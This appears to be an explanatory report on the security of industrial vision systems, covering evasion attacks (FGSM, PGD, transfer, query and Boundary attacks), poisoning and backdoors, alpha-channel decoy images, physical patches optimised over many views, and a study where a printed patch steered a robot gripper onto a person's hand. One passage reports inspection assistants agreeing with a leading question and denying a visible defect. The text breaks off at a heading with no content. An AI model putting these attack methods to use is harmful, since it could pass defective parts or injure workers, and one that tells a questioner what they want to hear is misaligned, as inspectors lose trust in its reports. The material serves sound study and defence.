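# Security of industrial computer vision: attacks on vision models and the standards that address them

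## What is an industrial vision system, and what would an attacker want from it?

An industrial vision system turns images into actions on a production line or a machine. It consists of a camera and its lighting, a connection that carries the image, a model that interprets it, and a controller that acts on the result. Manufacturers use these systems mainly for three tasks. Defect inspection finds bad parts and removes them from the line. Robot guidance locates a part so that an arm can grip, weld or place it. People detection monitors the space around a machine and slows or stops the machine when somebody comes too near.

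For decades, engineers wrote the rules for the interpreting step by hand, such as a minimum diameter for a drilled hole. Many newer systems use a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from example images. Networks cope better than handwritten rules with messy surfaces and varied defects. They also give an attacker new openings, because nobody can tell from a network's millions of internal numbers which images it will get wrong.

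### One image, from the lamp to the reject gate

In *Attacks on Smart Manufacturing Systems*, Maggi and Pogliani analysed the security of a teaching production line in Milan that makes toy mobile phones. The line cost about €250,000 and runs on the same kind of equipment as a real factory. A robot sets the circuit board into the lower half of the case, a camera station checks the half-built phone, and the next station fits the lid. Suppose the camera check uses a neural network.

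Inspection starts with the lamp. A scratch that throws a clear shadow under a low side light can vanish under flat light from above, so whoever controls the lamp partly controls what the camera can record. The camera fires as the phone passes and converts the light into a grid of numbers. A cable or network carries the grid to a computer, which *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (Alzarooni, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) calls the "decision station". The paper notes that in circuit-board manufacture, a component can take less than ten seconds to pass the camera and reach its place in the assembly, which leaves little time for a person to look at every image.

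Software on the computer then crops, shrinks and rescales the picture. This can hide defects even without an attacker. For example, a model cannot find a defect near the border of an image if the border has been cropped out. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of inspection models by the car-parts maker Valeo and the chip maker Intel, therefore omits the common step of cropping each image to its centre.

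The model scores the prepared image, and the software compares the score with a threshold. The verdict goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that operates machinery, and the PLC opens a reject gate or lets the phone pass. On the Milan line, the stations also report to a manufacturing execution system, the software that schedules the work and tracks each part.

The other two uses share most of this chain but differ in what the model outputs. A guidance model outputs a position and an angle, and an error sends the arm to the wrong place. A people detector reports whether somebody is there. A false detection stops production unnecessarily, while a missed person leaves a machine running beside them. A camera used this way may count as a safety component, a part whose failure endangers people.

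### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Engineers can train an inspection model in two ways. A supervised defect classifier learns from labelled images of good and bad parts, but a well-run factory makes few bad parts, and a new defect may not resemble earlier ones. An anomaly detector learns mostly or only from images of good parts and scores how much a new image differs from them. PatchCore, a widely used detector, stores features from the good training images in a memory bank and compares each new image with them. Researchers often call such models "unsupervised", but Baitieva and colleagues prefer "one-class" because somebody still has to pick out the good images beforehand.

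The detector assigns an image x an anomaly score A(x), and the system rejects the part when A(x) exceeds a threshold t. A missed defect is a defective part whose score falls below t, and a false reject is a good part whose score lies above it. Lowering t reduces missed defects but increases false rejects, and raising t does the reverse. An attacker can try to cause either error by altering the image. The test attacks in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) raise A(x) for good parts and lower it for defective ones, within a fixed limit on how much the image may change.

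Researchers mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random defective sample above a random good one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect ranking. But a factory has to pick a threshold for rejecting parts, and a model with a decent AUROC can perform poorly at that threshold. Baitieva and colleagues therefore also report the share of good parts that pass when the threshold lets through 2% of the bad ones. On VAD, a set of production images of a single product with more than 20 kinds of real defect, PatchCore reached an AUROC of 88.0%. At the 2% setting it passed 16.5% of the good parts, so a plant that required that setting would have thrown away about five good parts in six.

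Labelled defects helped less than one would expect. DevNet, a supervised method trained on 1,000 images of bad parts from the same product, reached 89.0% but passed only 12.5% of good parts at the 2% setting. DRA, another supervised method, passed 21.3%. Baitieva and colleagues suspect that the artificial defects some of these methods add to the real ones do not resemble the defects in the test. Image size mattered more in some cases. Increasing it from 256 to 512 pixels a side raised PatchCore's pass rate for good parts, averaged over three datasets, from 40.9% to 60.0%, while another model, RD4AD, got slightly worse.

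These figures affect how all research on attacks should be read. Published models exceed 99.9% AUROC on MVTec AD, the laboratory-made image set on which most recent research concentrates. An experiment that shows an attack collapsing that performance therefore starts from a baseline that real production lines seldom reach. GLASS, a recent leading model, scored 79.2% on VAD without any attack.

### Dirt, drift and malice

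Ordinary disturbances can do as much damage as one might fear from sabotage. Baitieva and colleagues added noise, blur, shadows, colour shifts and changes of perspective to images from three datasets. PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, and RD4AD's fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, slightly worse than chance. Real changes of lighting, background and camera angle in photographs of aircraft-engine blades hurt some models much less. MMR fell from 84.8% to 81.8%, while GLASS lost seventeen points.

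Those disturbances are not designed to fool a model, whereas an attacker looks for the change that moves the score furthest in the wanted direction while staying small enough to escape notice. Tolerating a dirty lens is therefore no evidence that a model can withstand a deliberate attack. Plant operators also can't tell from a rise in missed defects on a dashboard whether the cause is a failing lamp or a saboteur.

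Training data can also contain accidental errors. Human inspectors can miss up to 25% of certain defect types, according to older research that Baitieva and colleagues cite, and the bad parts they miss end up among the "good" training images.

### Ways in

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the image, or the scene in front of the camera, so that a trained model in use gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A printed or displayed pattern placed in the scene for this purpose is called an adversarial patch.

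Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker manipulates either the training images (data poisoning) or a pre-trained component that the builder will reuse (model poisoning). Either kind can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of a chosen trigger, such as a small mark on the part.

An attacker using conventional intrusion needs no knowledge of machine learning. Once inside the network, they can raise the threshold, replay an old image of a good part, or send the PLC a "pass" result that no model produced. On the Milan line, Maggi and Pogliani found that messages between the controllers, the operator panels and the execution system were unencrypted.

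An intruder who can overwrite the system's verdict would often have no reason to craft adversarial examples. The best reason to do so is concealment, because a changed threshold leaves a trace in a configuration file, whereas a slightly altered image passes through software that is working as intended. Evasion also makes sense for an attacker who never gets into the network and can touch only the part or the scene.

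The difficulty of evasion depends on what the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's internals and can calculate which pixels to change, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs, or less. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE still updates, describes a range from full knowledge of the internals to access only to the physical place where the data originates. Many factories probably fall between these extremes, since, as MITRE points out, organisations often take an openly published model design and train it further on their own data. An outsider who guesses the design can build a similar model, develop an attack on it, and hope the attack also works on the factory's model.

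### Who would attack, and with what access

Maggi and Pogliani consider attackers who work for a competitor, want money, or want to hurt a factory's reputation. They include extortion, in which the attacker introduces hidden defects and then demands payment to reveal which batches contain them. The table adds two more attackers who could gain, a supplier with bad parts to sell and a state.

| Attacker | Aim | Useful error | Likely access |
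|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier with bad parts | Payment for a batch that the buyer ought to refuse | Missed defects | The parts, their surfaces and labels; feedback through returned goods |
| Insider or contractor | A bribe, a grievance, a mistake to cover up | Either kind | Training images, thresholds, workstations, the camera mount |
| Competitor | Recalls, higher costs, stolen know-how | Either kind | None at first; a bribed insider or a compromised software supplier |
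| Extortionist | Ransom for a list of bad batches, or for a restart | Missed defects or a stopped line | The factory network, often by way of the office network |
| State | Sabotage of a plant or product that matters strategically | Any, including failure to stop for a person | Networks, suppliers and insiders, with time to prepare |

Unlike the other attackers, the supplier doesn't need to break in, because its contract already puts its goods in front of the camera. But its knowledge is poor. It learns which parts failed only when they come back, perhaps weeks later, so probing a model this way is slow. Maggi and Pogliani did not analyze this route, since they assumed that the sensors themselves were trustworthy and that an attacker would forge the signals coming from them.

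Contractors may be the more worrying group in practice. These outside specialists often write the control programs on their own computers and bring them into the plant on portable media, outside the control of the factory's IT staff. Maggi and Pogliani add that contractors could be bribed or extorted. An attacker on a neighbouring network might need little more than the ability to change one field in the production database.

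An attacker who targets guidance or people detection more often wants a stoppage or an injury than a bad part. The trade article *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems* (Amos, 2025) mentions a picking robot that drops its product and a safety gate that shuts and halts a whole line. It also notes a limit on all five attackers, which is that somebody needs access to either the data pipeline or the production line to fool the model.

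### Laws, standards and drafts

Which of these attacks a manufacturer has to guard against depends on documents that differ in how binding they are. A law is binding, and an authority can enforce it. A standard is a technical document from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. EU law connects the two through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a manufacturer who follows it gains a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers. Within a standard, "shall" marks a requirement that a manufacturer has to meet before claiming conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation. Some documents contain only guidance, so a claim to comply with them means little.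 A committee can still change a draft, which gives no presumption of conformity even when it is close to publication.

### The record of real attacks

In *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six public incident databases in November 2023 for real events in which somebody deliberately exploited a weakness in the AI part of a system and caused demonstrable harm. Six cases met all four conditions, and none came from a factory. In two of them, internet trolls taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse, and users slipped edited posts past Facebook's filters. Another 27 cases met the conditions in part, and most of these were demonstrations by people who meant no harm.

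In one of the six, two people in China used what MITRE calls a camera hijack attack to get past the facial recognition of a Shanghai tax office, and collected $77 million through false invoices. MITRE also lists phishing websites with company logos altered by hand. The altered logos got past the image model that looked for imitated brands, but other parts of the same security product caught the sites. Neither attack required the mathematical methods common in the research literature.

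The labels in these collections can be misleading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposed real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE's list, and found that many were not malicious or were part of research. MITRE labels as an "incident" a case in which outside researchers gained access to the code repository of the face-recognition company Clearview AI. Some factory entries describe malfunctions rather than attacks. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 242*, a robot fell on a worker in India after a sensor fault. Despite its title, the OECD's *Tesla Factory Robot Attacks Engineer, Causing Serious Injury* (2023) describes a robot that malfunctioned after somebody left it switched on during maintenance. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* is more relevant, but it is a research paper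 and does not document a crime.

Tuovinen and Halunen found no confirmed attack on an industrial vision model, and Amos, warning manufacturers in July 2025, named none either. This does not show that none has happened. Tuovinen and Halunen's search is about three years old, and they note that it could have missed cases that a company kept quiet, that never reached a database, or that were described in words outside the search terms. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), an anonymous survey of practitioners, found evasion and poisoning that the media had not covered, though less often than ordinary security incidents. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Comissoneru, Swann and Xia (2020) interviewed 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to detect an attack on their models.

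Attacks on factory vision are probably rare, if only because forging a test certificate costs less than making an adversarial patch. But a few successful attacks would barely change the record, because the plant would count a bad part that an attacker got past the camera as one more missed defect. It could investigate only if someone had kept both the image and the part.

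## How can a small change to an image defeat an inspection model?

An evasion attack on a digital image is a search. The attacker has a picture x of, say, a cracked casting, which an anomaly detector scores above the reject threshold t. They look for a second picture x′ that looks the same and scores below t. Researchers replace "looks the same" with something they can measure, a perturbation budget. This is the largest change that the attack may make under a stated measure of distance, and its symbol is ε (epsilon). The attacker's problem is then:

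minimise A(x′) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

A(x′) is the anomaly score of the altered image, and ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), adjacent levels differ by 1/255. A budget of 2/255 lets every pixel become up to two levels lighter or darker, which hardly anyone would notice on a screen. Some studies instead use the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a large change in a few pixels if the rest stay the same.

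To make the system reject a good part, the attacker maximises A(x′) under the same limit. Against a classifier, which outputs a label such as "bolt", the attacker maximises the loss ℓ(x′; y). Training reduces this loss, which grows as the output moves away from the correct label y. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* describes both versions.

### One step along the gradient

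The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which dates from 2015, solves the problem approximately in one step. It uses the gradient ∇A(x), a list with one number per pixel that gives how fast the score rises as that pixel gets brighter. Anyone with white-box access can compute this list with the same software that trains networks. FGSM throws away the sizes of the numbers, keeps their signs, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that lowers the score:

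x′ = x − ε · sign(∇A(x))

The function sign(·) turns each positive number into +1 and each negative one into −1. Replacing the minus with a plus raises the score and produces a false reject.

Such tiny changes add up across pixels, as in a simple detector whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose the score is A(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where wᵢ is the weight on pixel i and b is a constant. The gradient is then the list of weights. Moving pixel i by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, so moving every pixel this way lowers it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If that sum is 100 and ε is 2/255, the score can shift by about 0.78. A defect's score then falls from 0.90 to about 0.12, which is below a threshold of 0.50, so the system passes the part.

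Random noise of the same size would barely change the score. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, which again gives an absolute sum of 100. If every pixel moves two levels up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.008, a hundredth of the shift the attack causes.

The score of the defect in this example must fall by 0.40 for it to pass, which takes a change of slightly more than one level per pixel. A change of exactly one level would leave the score at 0.508, and the system would still reject the defect. A fainter defect with a starting score of 0.60 would pass after a one-level change. Pixels that are already black or white can change in only one direction, so the shift in score on a real image would be somewhat smaller.

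### Many small steps

For a linear score, one FGSM step is the best possible attack (apart from those black and white pixels). A neural network is not linear. Its gradient at x holds only near x, and after a full step the useful direction for many pixels may have reversed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, write it for anomaly detectors as:

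xₙ₊₁ = P{ xₙ + α · sign(∇[y · A(xₙ)]) }

The number y is +1 for a good part and −1 for a defective one, so the same formula raises the first score and lowers the second. The step size is α, n counts the steps, and P is the projection that keeps the image within the budget. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, x₀ = x. In a common variant, which *ATAC* (2025) describes, the start is a random point within the budget.
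2. Compute the gradient of the score at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by α in the useful direction.
4. Return any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until N steps are complete, and use the last image.

With a limit ε of 2/255 and a step size α of 0.5/255, a pixel that keeps moving in the same direction reaches its limit after four steps. It then moves back only if the gradient changes sign. The L2 version divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign, so the pixels with the largest gradients move furthest.

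Cao and colleagues ran PGD against five detectors on the toothbrush images of MVTec AD, changing each pixel value by at most 2/255, or two brightness levels. Without the attack, the detectors' AUROC ranged from 85.3% for CFlow to 100% for CFA. Under attack, all five fell to 0, which is worse than guessing because every defective toothbrush scored lower than every good one. This complete reversal was possible because the test altered images of both groups, whereas a supplier trying to pass off bad parts would alter only the bad ones. These results also cover only one of the data set's 15 categories, and the attack had full access to each model. Still, failure under such a small change leaves little doubt that these detectors had almost no robustness to this attack.

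### Without the model's internals

Developing an attack on a similar model, the outsider's option described earlier, is called a transfer attack. The attacker runs FGSM or PGD against the substitute and submits the resulting images to the real target. This works to the extent that the two models rely on similar features, which is more likely if both started from the same public network. Researchers still test whether attacks transfer between the newest models. *Forbid Your Attention* (2026) crafts images on BLIP-2, a model that combines vision and language, and tries them on others. A factory intruder has a harder task than a researcher because, without feedback, they can't tell whether an image will work until the part has gone through inspection.

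A query attack uses repeated trials on the target instead of a substitute model. If the system reveals its score, the attacker can brighten one pixel slightly, darken it slightly, and estimate the slope from the difference in score. Testing each pixel separately takes two queries per pixel, so a 256 by 256 grey image would need 131,072 queries for a single gradient, or about 15 days at one image every ten seconds. Practical methods test random patterns across many pixels at once and need far fewer queries. An attacker who buys the same inspection product and runs it at home isn't limited by the speed of the production line, but the copy will lack the factory's own training.

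If the system reveals only "pass" or "reject", an attacker can use the Boundary Attack. It starts with an image that the model accepts, such as one of a good part, and changes it step by step towards an image of a bad part, keeping only the changes that the model still accepts. The final image looks like the bad part but still passes.

*Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares the Boundary Attack with FGSM on YOLO, a widely used model that finds and outlines objects in an image. It uses mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a model finds with how accurately it places them. The paper's table gives a drop in mAP of 25.3% for the Boundary Attack and 15.2% for FGSM, but the text gives 25.3% as the level to which mAP fell. On either reading, the Boundary Attack harmed the model without access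 to its internals, but the size of the damage is unclear.

### What leaves anomaly detectors exposed

An attacker can find small changes to an image that sharply change the output of any neural network, but anomaly detectors have a further weakness. A classifier learns from thousands of good and bad parts, whereas an anomaly detector sees few defects or none, so little or nothing in its training penalises it for giving a slightly altered crack a low anomaly score. The same shortage limits the usual defence, which is to train on attacked images. *PatchGuard* (2025) found that the version of this training that alters the images themselves was ineffective because there were no defect images to alter.

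An attacker tries to change the image in a way that reduces the detector's score. Some detectors reconstruct the image with a network trained to reproduce good parts, and score the difference between the image and its reconstruction. The attacker then looks for a change that makes the network reproduce the defect too. Other detectors measure how far the image's features are from those of good parts, so the attacker looks for a change that moves the features closer.

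The system then compares the score with a single threshold, t. An attacker only has to move the score across t, which takes very little change to the image if the score was already close. Baitieva and colleagues showed on VAD that the scores of good and bad parts overlap far more on real production images than on laboratory images, so many defective parts probably have scores close to t before any attack.

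Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification in DINOv2-based Few-Shot Anomaly Detection*, attacked a detector that needs no training on the product. DINOv2 is an openly released network from Meta that converts each small square of an image, called a patch, into a list of numbers describing it. The detector, AnomalyDINO, stores these lists for between one and 16 pictures of good parts. It scores each patch of a new image by its distance from the nearest stored patch, and the image's score is the mean of the highest 1% of patch scores. At the resolution in the study, a square image has 1,024 patches, so about ten of them determine its score. False rejects should therefore be easier to cause than missed defects, because disturbing ten patches anywhere on a good part would probably be enough, while hiding a large defect requires lowering the scores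 of most of the patches that cover it.

Khan and Krawczyk considered the nearest-neighbour comparison unsuitable for computing gradients directly, so they attached a small linear classifier to DINOv2 and trained it to tell defective patches from good ones. They ran FGSM through this classifier with a budget of 8/255, then discarded the classifier and gave the altered images to the unmodified detector. The table shows the AUROC before and after the attack on MVTec AD and on VisA, a harder set of 12 kinds of object.

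| Good images stored | MVTec AD, before → after | VisA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% → 61.1% | 85.7% → 52.8% |
| 4 | 97.6% → 59.7% | 91.2% → 52.2% |
| 16 | 98.3% → 61.1% | 93.8% → 52.4% |

Storing more good images improved the detector's results on clean images but not on attacked ones. On VisA, the attacked detector performed close to chance. Another of the study's measures, F1-max, understates the damage: it fell only from 97.7% to 85.0% on MVTec AD with 16 stored images. F1-max uses whichever threshold works best after the attack, and most of the test images in MVTec AD show defects, so a system that rejected everything would also score well.

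These figures probably understate the danger. Khan and Krawczyk point out that they used a single-step attack and that the stand-in classifier may not have found the worst directions. Cao and colleagues had already run PGD directly against SPADE, which also compares features with their nearest stored neighbours, and reduced it to 0 with a quarter of the budget. The two experiments used different models and images, so their results are only roughly comparable.

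The stand-in also reduces what an attacker has to know. The gradient came from a public network and a home-made classifier, without using the factory's stored images. Someone who knew only that a plant used DINOv2, and who had some pictures with the defects marked, might be able to carry out a similar attack.

Khan and Krawczyk also looked for a sign that an image had been attacked. They converted the scores into probabilities of a defect and measured the entropy of each, which is highest at 50% and lowest near 0 or 100%. With one stored image on MVTec AD, average entropy rose from 0.12 on clean images to 0.49 on attacked ones, so a plant could send the uncertain cases to a person. On VisA it rose less, from 0.41 to 0.66. But entropy is high only when the probability is near 50%. A stronger attack that pushed a defect's score well below the threshold would lower the entropy again, and the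 system would pass the defect with high confidence.

### Fasteners, and what people still recognise

Sorting parts is a different task from finding defects, and the model learns it from labelled examples of every class. In *Evaluating the Impact of Cyberattacks on AI-Based Machine Vision Systems*, Tummala, Agarwal and colleagues tested a classifier that identifies screws, bolts, nuts and washers during assembly. The classifier used EfficientNet-b0, a compact pre-trained network, and they attacked it using FGSM with full knowledge of the model. Its accuracy and confidence both fell, so training on every class evidently didn't protect it.

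The system also used Grad-CAM to produce heat maps of the image areas that most influenced its result. The maps were skewed on attacked images, which Tummala and colleagues regard as a way to detect the attack. This may work against FGSM, but an attacker who knows about the maps can add them to the attack's objective and search for an image that produces both the wrong label and a plausible map.

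People still identified the fasteners in the attacked images accurately and confidently. A human check therefore helps when the task is to tell a bolt from a washer. It is less clear that it would help with hairline cracks, which inspectors can miss even in unaltered images, or on a line that allows only a few seconds per part.

### A second picture behind the transparency

Jiang and colleagues mainly study an attack that needs no gradient. Some image files store a fourth value for each pixel besides red, green and blue. This alpha value sets how opaque the pixel is, from 0 for fully transparent to 1 for solid. An image viewer blends a partly transparent pixel with the background, usually white, while much vision software drops the alpha value and passes on only the three colours. In the Alpha Channel Attack, the colours hold a decoy picture, and the alpha values make an image viewer display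 a different one.

The calculation is short. Against a white background, a grey pixel with decoy brightness D and opacity α appears with brightness αD + (1 − α). Setting this equal to V, the brightness that a person should see, and solving for α gives:

α = (1 − V) / (1 − D)

If the visible picture's brightness V is 0.7 and the decoy's brightness D is 0.4, the opacity α is 0.5 and the blend comes to 0.7, which matches the visible picture. Opacity can't exceed 1, so the decoy must be no brighter than the visible picture at any point. In the demonstration, people see a screw thread while the model receives an image of a cat.

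Jiang and colleagues define the attack as a small change to the alpha values that leaves the colours alone, but the demonstration changes the colours. A model that discards alpha would give exactly the same output if only the alpha values had changed. The picture of the cat misleads the model, and it replaces the original picture completely, with no ε to limit how much the colours change.

Jiang and colleagues gave five such images to three models that describe images in words: ChatGPT-4o, Kimi and DeepSeek-VL2. ChatGPT-4o described the first as a close-up of a light-coloured puppy and the second as a tropical fish. Its score on BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference description, fell from 0.45 to between 0.05 and 0.12. These captions seem to be fair descriptions of the pictures the models received, so the fault lay in how the software loaded the file. Some of the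 scores should also be treated with caution, because Kimi has identical language scores for the clean image and the fifth attack, although it described a screw thread in one case and a forest in the other.

Jiang and colleagues then made similar images from pictures of welds, circuit boards and cracked metal. They took the large differences they measured between the decoy and the visible picture as evidence of damage to detection, but any successful decoy will differ from what it hides. Their tests of the alpha attack on YOLO and on an image generator put the altered pictures into the training data, so they were poisoning experiments.

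The mismatch is easy to find. Jiang and colleagues' detector blends each image with white, compares the result with the plain colours, and flags large differences. It missed 4.6% of 1,000 attack images and wrongly flagged 3.2% of 1,000 harmless ones. A plant could also refuse files with transparency, since industrial cameras normally send frames without it. *An Integrated and Robust Vision System for Internal and External Thread Defect* nevertheless ranks alpha attacks among the most severe threats to image recognition, above patches. For a line that takes images straight from a camera, patches seem the greater threat. Alpha attacks are more plausible where people upload files, as they do when they assemble training data.

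### Inspectors that take a question

Some newer inspection models connect images with language. Many build on CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. This lets them judge a part against a phrase such as "damaged bolt" without any pictures of damaged bolts. *Analyzing VLM-Based Approaches for Anomaly Classification and Segmentation* (2026) measured an AUROC of 91.6% on MVTec AD for one CLIP-based model, AnomalyCLIP, but 61.2% for another, WinCLIP.

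*Backdoor as Probe* (September 2026) still describes CLIP as vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. CLIP's weights are public, so an attacker can compute gradients through it, as Khan and Krawczyk did through DINOv2. Inspection models built on CLIP probably inherit this weakness, but that is an inference from CLIP's behaviour as a general classifier.

An attack can also change such a model's output without producing the answer a saboteur needs. Liu and Lao (2026) argue in *VisInject* that the success rates of 60–80% often reported for attacks on vision-language models combine cases where the output changed with cases where the attacker's chosen content appeared. A garbled answer might stop a production line, but the model must answer "no defect" for a cracked part to pass inspection.

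The wording of a question can also make an inspection assistant miss a defect, without any change to the image. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants small enough to run inside a factory, mostly with 4 billion parameters or fewer, on 410 images and nearly 12,000 questions. In one example, an assistant reported exposed, frayed copper wires when asked neutrally about a cable. When asked to confirm that the same picture showed no major defects, it described intact insulation. The paper presents such questions as everyday carelessness, not as attacks, but an intruder who can edit the stored question could cause the same error deliberately.

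### Why not change the verdict instead?

An intruder who can forge the inspection result seldom needs to alter an image, especially where the plant keeps no images, because a forged "pass" then has the same effect as an altered image on every part. Even an intruder who can reach only the images can replay an old picture of a good part instead of altering a new one.

The objection is weaker when the verdict is better protected than the image. A camera may send its images over an open network to a locked-down computer, which sends its verdicts over a separate, authenticated link. An intruder on the camera's network can then change the images but not the verdicts. Whether the intruder should substitute an old image or alter the current one still depends on what the plant records.

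Overview AI's *Detecting Loose Fasteners on Reflective, Oily Assemblies*, a page from a maker of inspection cameras, describes a system that stores an image of each part and a log of the decisions, partly for customer audits. With such an archive, a plant can run the model again on the stored images. This check detects a forged "pass", because the model will reject the part. It doesn't detect an image that was altered before the system saved it, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time. It also doesn't detect an old picture of a good part, but that picture may show the wrong serial number or exactly match an earlier frame. Sensor noise makes an exact match almost impossible on a working camera.

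The altered image has the right serial number and surface marks, but it also still shows the defect. An auditor who opened the file after a complaint would see the crack, just as people could still recognise the attacked fasteners. The auditor would most likely blame the model for missing it. That may suit an attacker who wants the failure to look like an ordinary mistake, but one who needs the defect to stay hidden would do better to use the old picture.

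An attacker who alters the image also faces practical obstacles that laboratory tests leave out. Most experiments edit the picture at the size the model receives, but a camera frame is larger, and the software crops and shrinks it first. A change of two brightness levels can disappear when the image is shrunk or compressed. The attacker has to include those steps in the gradient calculation or insert the pattern after them. Anyone who can write to the decision station's memory at that point can probably change the verdict as well. PGD needs a new gradient for every step on every image, and a fast line may not leave time to compute them. A fixed pattern, computed once and added to every frame, avoids the delay but usually has a weaker effect.

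Editing pixels makes the most sense for an intruder who controls the camera or its link but can't change the model's verdict directly, and whose target plant rechecks its archived images by machine. A supplier with bad parts to sell never touches the image file, so anything it does to mislead the model, such as adding a printed patch, has to be on the part when the camera takes the picture.

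## Do attacks work through the physical scene and the camera sensor?

Printing, lighting, the lens and the sensor all alter a pattern on a part before it reaches the model. Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. A part that lies at an angle on the conveyor rotates the pattern, distance shrinks it, and a glossy surface may reflect the lamp straight into the lens. An attacker who works in the scene can't choose the exact value of every pixel, as they could by editing an image file, so they need a pattern that still misleads the model after changes they can predict only roughly.

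Attacks can work through a camera, but some printed patches have had little effect. In an early test, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) showed altered pictures to an image classifier through a phone camera. A large fraction still fooled it, although the attack made no allowance for the camera. Later, *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) tested digitally made patches that were printed and placed in the scene. They lowered the average confidence of two object detectors only from 0.96 to 0.88 (YOLOv3) and from 0.98 to 0.93 (Faster R-CNN), so both still found the objects. When the researchers compared two patches with their printed copies, more than 99% of the pixels had a different value, and the largest change exceeded 200 brightness levels out of 255.

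### Optimising for many views at once

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a pattern for its average effect over many simulated views. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) traces robust attacks of this kind to 3D-printed objects that fooled classifiers despite noise, different lighting and different camera angles. For a patch δ, the attacker's problem is:

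maximise over δ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D, ₜ∼T [ ℓ( paste(x, δ, t); y ) ]

D is a collection of scene images x with their correct labels y. T is the range of changes the attacker expects, and t is one random draw from it, such as turning the patch by 12 degrees, shrinking it by a tenth and darkening it slightly. The function paste(x, δ, t) applies t to the patch δ and puts the result into the image x. As before, ℓ is the loss, and E is its mean over all the draws. In each round, software draws a batch of images and changes, computes the gradient of the mean loss for every pixel of the patch, and takes a small step, much as PGD does. There is usually no ε, so the patch can have any colour the printer can produce, and its size is the main limit.

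Suppose a cracked part scores 0.90 against a threshold of 0.50, and the camera may see it turned by −20, 0 or +20 degrees. A specialised patch lowers the score by 0.70 when the part is straight but by only 0.05 at the other two angles, an average of 0.27. An all-round patch lowers it by 0.45 at every angle. EOT selects the all-round patch because its average reduction is larger, and the cracked part then passes inspection at all three angles with a score of 0.45.

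However, a high average does not guarantee that the patch works at any particular angle. A patch that lowered the score by 0.80 at two angles and 0.10 at the third would average 0.57 and beat the all-round patch, yet the system would still reject the part at the third angle. EOT also makes a patch robust only to the changes that the attacker simulated.

### A robot arm that closed on a hand

In *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm* (2022), Jia, Poskitt and colleagues used a printed patch to make an industrial robot grip a person's hand. The robot was a UR10e, a collaborative arm designed to work beside people without a fence. It ran a card-picking system that an industrial company had developed as a case study. A person holds out a card, and a camera on the gripper films it. YOLOv3 detects the card and outputs the position of its centre. The arm follows the card until that position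 has stayed the same for two seconds, then closes the gripper.

Jia and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the detector's internals and the rules that turned its output into commands. The attacker could alter the cards but not the software. The researchers stuck a patch on the card and designed it to shift the detected location from the card to the hand holding it.

Choosing the location involves discarding all but the best candidate boxes, a step that gives no useful gradient. They therefore worked with the scores behind the boxes and minimised, in simplified form:

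S(card) + 1 / S(hand)

S(card) is the sum of the detector's scores over the real card, and S(hand) is the sum over the hand. The total falls when the card's scores decrease or the hand's scores increase. The calculation also includes the confidence threshold below which the system ignores a detection.

To keep the patch effective when printed and moved, they trained it on 50 photographs with different cards, people, angles and distances. They varied its position at random and its size by up to 20%. They also scanned printed patches, measured the colour shift, and corrected for it before the final print. They estimated that a ten-second video would give an attacker enough training images.

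The team ran 40 trials on the arm. In 20 of them, the patch only had to disturb the reported location, and it succeeded 90% of the time. In the other 20, it had to steer the gripper to the hand. The gripper closed on the hand in five of these (25%) and missed the card in the rest. The paper's combined success rate of 57.5% mixes the two aims and is a poor measure of the danger to people. With only 20 trials, the 25% result is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 49%. Even 9% would be alarming for a machine that repeats the same movement all day.

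The UR10e has 14 safety functions, including an emergency stop and limits on speed and force. These functions kept the contact mild enough for the team to use real hands, but didn't prevent it, because closing the gripper at a permitted force is a normal command. The patch caused an error in the model that selects where to grip, but the severity of the injury depended on limits that the model couldn't change. The same error on an arm with a blade or a welding torch could be far worse.

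The set-up also favoured the attack. The hand was always next to the card, the patch was conspicuous, and the system had no separate check for hands. Jia and colleagues concede that such a check might have weakened the attack.

### What later patch tests found

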